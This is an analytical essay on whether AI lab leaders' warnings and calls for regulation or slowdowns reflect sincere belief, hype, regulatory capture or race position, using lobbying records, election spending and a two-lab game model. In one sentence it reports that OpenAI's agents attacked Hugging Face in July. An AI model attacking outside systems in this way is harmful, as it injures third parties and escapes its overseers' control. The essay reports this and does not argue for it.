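A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used numbers to argue for staying in the race. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when a less careful company does, then Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The conclusion follows if the two numbers are right. But they depend on Anthropic being much more careful than its rivals, which the signatories deny, and on its presence not making everyone go faster. If its presence does speed everyone up, the 80% figure has to be lower too.

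### Lobbying and election money

Leaders' calls for regulation have often come with lobbying to soften it. In 2023, while Altman was touring the world asking for global rules, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the AI Act. In the summer of 2025, during the fight over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena at the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode, who supported the bill. OpenAI said it was looking for links between its critics and Musk, who was suing the company, while Calvin called the subpoena intimidation.

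Election spending is a better guide than lobbying to what people want, because much of it must be disclosed and donors can't get the money back. In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group wants one national AI standard in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a transparency law for frontier AI. In 2025 Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump.

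Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. It dropped its commitment to pause the same month. The donation supports Amodei's public position, though it is about 0.025% of what Anthropic raised in November.

Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, which back candidates friendly to the AI industry. It also spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI, so the comparison overstates its AI lobbying. Its spending is consistent with Zuckerberg's public statements, since he has never asked for strict rules.

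The widest gap between what leaders say and what they fund is at OpenAI. In November 2026 Brockman signed an essay calling for every lab to accept limits on superintelligence, after helping to fund a group that campaigned against Bores, a New York legislator whose law required much less of them. He gave the money personally, and he could say that he has always wanted national rules and objects only to a patchwork of state ones. But Congress had passed no such rules when the group campaigned against Bores, so defeating him would have reduced protection in New York without adding any nationally.

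## Do competition and strategy explain the shifts?

Brockman donated to oppose milder limits than the ones he later signed, and critics conclude from records like his that lab leaders warn of danger for commercial reasons. Some critics think fear sells AI, in which case every company selling AI should spread it. Others think leaders want protection from competitors, in which case mainly the strongest companies should ask for rules.

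The table sets out five explanations. Several can be true at once, because a leader can sincerely believe a warning that also makes money.

| Explanation | What leaders should do if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief, updated by events | Worry more after incidents and less after good safety results | Growing calm while the dangers they described come closer |
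| Hype that flatters the product | Warn most when they need customers or investors | Sellers of AI who play the danger down |
| Regulatory capture (rules shaped to serve the companies they should restrain) | Ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves | Exempting rivals, or fighting rules that would burden them |
| Position in the race | Favour limits when ahead and resist them when behind | Followers who want limits, or front-runners who fight them |
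| Audience and political climate | Change the message with the listener | Repeating it to people who don't want to hear it |

### Belief that follows events

The early warnings look sincere. Altman and Musk gave theirs before either had an AI lab to promote. In his Obsolete article *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely bets that what the founders said a decade ago was close to what they thought. An employee at one lab, who had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant", told him that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Coxon similarly said that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were a marketing device.

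The change in 2026 could also be a response to events. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by September Altman and Amodei were both calling for a slower pace.

Altman's calmer years are harder to explain this way. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his next two long essays didn't mention extinction. Over the same period AI became much more capable, and he came to think superintelligence was close. He may have been reassured because chatbots mostly do what people ask. Lovely considers this possibility and thinks it would be a grave mistake to conclude from chatbots' behavior that anyone can control a superintelligence.

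Sincere belief can also explain almost any shift after the fact, because there is always some earlier event that could have changed a leader's mind. This explanation can be tested only if leaders say in advance which results would change their minds. Amodei promised to stop if AI proves impossible to build safely, without saying what evidence would persuade him.

### Does fear sell?

The technology columnist Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, calls alarm about superintelligence "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a company's boasts but presents them as bad news. Saying that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists further benefits to companies: talk of existential risk helps with hiring by making jobs at the labs sound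 important, and it encourages investment by suggesting that countries must race to build the strongest systems.

These benefits give a company a reason to keep talking about risk, but they exist whether or not the danger is real, so they don't show that anyone is lying. Anthropic is the clearest case, since Amodei has centred its brand on safety and transparency, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

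Lovely objects that if fear of extinction served technology companies, the heads of those with the most to gain should be spreading it, but most play the risk down. When he wrote, in late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Nvidia's value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Yet Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who had said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". His successor, Andy Jassy, praised AI's benefits to shareholders and did not mention extinction. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction on television, called for regulation without answering the question. Lovely adds that Altman and Amodei had become more optimistic as their companies grew.

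This is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence about start-ups, because a young lab with no product, unlike Amazon or Apple, had to persuade people that it mattered. Lovely accepts that AI companies may once have needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, but says they no longer do.

By 2026 some investors were complaining about the warnings. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, the technology investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which has fed opposition to data centres. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* similarly argues that executives who tell people a product may replace them, or worse, should not be surprised when people believe it. Amodei answered that the real cause was "a crisis of trust" and that the fairest criticism of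 AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

The warnings did not visibly hurt Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. One company can therefore gain a reputation for responsibility from its warnings while the public's fear hurts the whole industry. That would explain why other companies and their investors want Amodei to be quiet, but it doesn't establish his motive for giving the warnings.

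### The distraction argument

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called it a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into a formal argument:

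1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment in AI, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, (c) lets companies frame the public debate around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to focus their laws on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harms of today's AI.

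The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues tested them. For each of the four effects, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as they are in many industries, but tobacco and energy companies used that prominence to play down risks. Companies still spend much of their effort on current embarrassments. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, Pichai called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Politicians did not neglect current harms either, since Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

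They also reject the second premise, because attention is not fixed and a rule written for current harms may reduce future ones. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone who fears biased systems might spend a safety budget on cleaning training data, which may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Uuk and colleagues show that there is little evidence that talk of extreme risks distracts from present harms, but they have not measured how much attention each subject would have received otherwise. One of their examples of attention to present harms, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. However, Saeri's team later found that far more AI makers acknowledge discrimination than misalignment in their official documents, which supports Uuk and colleagues on framing.

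The argument also concerns effects rather than motives, since an executive could mention extinction to distract lawmakers and fail. But that motive fits Altman badly, because he stopped mentioning extinction and kept writing about job losses, one of the present-day worries.

### Rules that protect the strong

Doctorow's main theory is that the labs fear one another. Customers can easily switch chatbots. At a trade fair last year, he asked every maker of AI gadgets what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could switch with a click. A lab that spends billions on a model may therefore lose its customers to the next one. An agreement to stop competing would end this, but it would break antitrust law and leave the market to Chinese open models, which he estimates are four months behind. In his view, fear of superintelligence gives the labs a story that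 might persuade the government to permit the agreement and shut out the Chinese models.

A cartel needs nearly every large producer to join. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that this is unlikely to happen in AI, because Zuckerberg does not want to join one and technology executives seem naturally suited to cut-throat competition.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has made a narrower charge, saying on the podcast he co-hosts that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily meet. Doescher (2026) gives a financial reason in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that unless its revenue keeps accelerating, Anthropic cannot afford to lose the oligopoly it shares.

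Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

Exempting small companies answers only part of the charge. If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue, 4% for a company earning $500 million, and 20% for one earning $100 million. California's SB 53 spares the smallest company because its main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. But a company just above that threshold would spend about 130 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as Anthropic, and it is more likely than the smallest company to become a serious rival.

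Anthropic's record on SB 1047 doesn't settle whether it sought regulatory capture. The LessWrong post *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* criticizes the company for never formally endorsing the bill, even after winning major changes. A company seeking capture should have wanted the law, although it might also have wanted a weak one. OpenAI opposed the bill, which fits capture less well, unless it expected to get something better from Washington.

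Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice between regulation and competition. Kahn's example is San Francisco, which regulates its restaurants closely and has more than 3,000 of them, even if big chains find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is fair about safety rules in general, but developing frontier AI costs billions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant, so regulation could limit competition more in an industry that already has few competitors.

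### Front-runners and followers

In 2026 the labs' positions on a slowdown roughly matched their places in the race. Anthropic, which Karpf describes as winning, wrote the plan for one, and Meta, which is trying to catch up, rejected it. In 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing.

In other cases, labs and their leaders did the opposite of what competitive self-interest would predict. Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the 2023 pause letter, although their labs trailed OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, then much smaller, cautiously favoured it.

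A company's position in the race may better explain which kind of limit it wants. Suppose the leading lab's models score 100 on some measure of ability and its rival's score 80. A speed limit of 10 points a year for every lab preserves the 20-point gap, while a ceiling of 120 lets the rival catch up as the leader waits. The leader should therefore prefer a speed limit and the rival a ceiling. In November, Amodei's proposals centred on speed, and OpenAI's centred on how capable models become. Musk also backed a ceiling when he signed the pause letter, at a time when his lab was just starting.

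The match is only suggestive, because the two plans overlap and both companies gave safety reasons for their choices. If rank decided these positions, Zuckerberg, as a follower, would welcome a ceiling, but he doesn't. He has released models for anyone to download, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a dispute over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. A company's product may shape its position in that dispute as much as its rank does.

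### Washington, investors, staff and voters

Altman supported government approval of AI models at his 2023 Senate hearing but opposed it at his 2025 hearing, after an administration hostile to regulation had taken office. The change of government explains this reversal better than anything in the technology does.

By September 2026, though, the labs were repeating an unwelcome message. On September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying "this is becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". That is hard to believe, because Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly at a time when Anthropic was preparing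 to sell shares. The campaign for pacing had also begun weeks before he resigned.

The influence of staff is a more persuasive explanation for the shifts in 2026. Researchers can leave for a rival, and Amodei says a reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit them. But it isn't clear whether staff were leading executives or following them. The July statement on pacing looked like pressure from employees, but Amodei signed it, according to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

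Investors probably had more influence in 2024, when Altman wrote "The Intelligence Age" while OpenAI was raising money. Lovely lists investors, lawyers and regulators among the pressures that came with growth, and thinks fear of regulation may have mattered most. Concern about voters best explains why some executives stopped predicting mass unemployment. The audience seems to affect what leaders leave out more than what they assert. For example, Altman did not mention extinction when he testified before the Senate in 2023.

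### Two labs that would both rather slow down

A small example shows why we cannot tell from a leader's words whether he is sincere. Two labs each choose to pace or to race. If they make the same choice, each earns 6 units from the market. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each lab would lose L units in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if both pace, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. A lab's expected payoff is its market earnings minus the probability of catastrophe times L.

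Suppose L is 50. If both labs pace, each gets 6 − 0.02 × 50 = 5. If only one races, it gets 10 − 0.06 × 50 = 7 and the other gets 2 − 3 = −1. If both race, each gets 6 − 5 = 1.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Lab A does better by racing whatever Lab B does. If Lab B doesn't race, Lab A gets 7 by racing and 5 by not racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and −1 by not racing. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' position in July. A leader who sincerely fears a catastrophe will race while calling for a binding deal, which looks like hypocrisy to outsiders.

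Whatever its rival does, a lab that slows down loses 4 units of earnings and cuts the probability of catastrophe by four percentage points. Slowing down is worthwhile only if 0.04 × L is more than 4, so L, the lab's loss from a catastrophe, must be above 100. At L = 200, for example, a lab whose rival races gets −10 by slowing down and −14 by racing.

A leader who hardly cares about catastrophe would also call for the deal. At L = 1, each lab gets 5.98 if both pace and 5.9 if both race. Doctorow's cynic, for whom L is zero, would want the deal too if a joint slowdown saved each lab 2 units of spending on chips, because he would get 8 from a deal and 6 from a race. He would still race until he got the deal. The cynic and the leader with L at 50 therefore make the same speeches and build the same models, so cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty if false, cannot show here whether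 a leader is sincere or strategic.

The example assumes that a lab adds to the danger by racing. On that assumption, continuing to race seems inconsistent with really expecting extinction, because anyone who expects it should put L far above 100. But Amodei believes that a careful lab at the frontier reduces the danger. If he is right, keeping up with a rival that will race anyway is better at any value of L, because it brings more money and less risk.

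Statements are more useful if the prize for racing alone is smaller. With L at 50 and a prize of 7 instead of 10, a lone racer gets 4, less than the 5 it would get by pacing alongside its rival. Each lab then wants to pace as long as it expects the other to, and a public promise can create that expectation. The quick replies to Amodei's essay in September would matter a great deal if the labs faced these payoffs, but the value that Zuckerberg puts on a two-month lead suggests that they don't.

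With the larger prize, a deal needs verification. A lab that signs and secretly races gets 7 instead of 5, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of just over 4 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, twice the most that any lab can earn from the market. Governments with good inspection don't need to know which leaders mean what they say, because the expected penalty deters cynics and believers alike.

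Actions that hurt a lab help in judging its leaders. In the example, only a lab with L above 100 slows down alone, so a lab that does so reveals a real fear, provided that slowing down hurts it. Anthropic's delay in November looks like such an act, but the company's shares rose that day.

### "Go ahead and slow down"

Sacks put this test to the labs directly in September 2026, soon after Amodei's essay. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He wanted them to stop seeking a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process to replace product liability. He thought liability and the market already disciplined them.

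He has a good point about antitrust. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that OpenAI had already been working with the other two labs on safety for several weeks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests how to organise safety talks without one. However, sharing safety research is legally easier than agreeing to hold back products, and only holding back products would slow the race.

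His challenge overlooks the incentive to cheat. Even if both labs agreed to slow down, each would gain by racing in secret, and he rejected the government role that could make the agreement binding. The agreement would also leave out Google, which is close behind, and China's open models, which are not far off. Leaders therefore ask others to impose restraint on everyone, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes. A leader who refuses to slow down first may be insincere, but in the two-lab example he may just have an L of 50.

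Sacks's charge about liability fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI backed a state bill to limit liability and Amodei's November outline would keep it. Liability and regulation can coexist, as in Europe. From December 9, EU rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, and the EU's AI Act applies as well.

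Anthropic has since met part of the challenge by delaying a training run without a law requiring it, though Amodei still wants the government to impose binding rules on his competitors.

### Should Amodei set the pace?

Karpf thinks Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, which he does not believe of Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require every lab to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is the best evidence for that prediction.

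Altman looks better than Amodei by Karpf's own test, because Altman postponed OpenAI's listing that month, citing safety. Either the test is unreliable or Karpf has misjudged Altman.

Karpf also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff around them do, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, he says, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

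Amodei agrees that a few AI leaders, himself included, should not be making these decisions, as he told CBS in November 2025 (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). His November 2026 outline would make embedded evaluators a legal duty, which answers the objection that Anthropic could send them away, but not Karpf's deeper objection that an industry should not design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. Karpf would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, which already has powers over unfair business practices, hold the companies liable for the harm they cause.

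METR's October assessment supports both men. METR disclosed that Anthropic had withheld evidence, which Enron's auditors never did with Enron, but it could not force Anthropic to publish that evidence. Outside assessment can still work when the assessed company pays for it. Bank fees fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank supervisors, but its examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot replace them.
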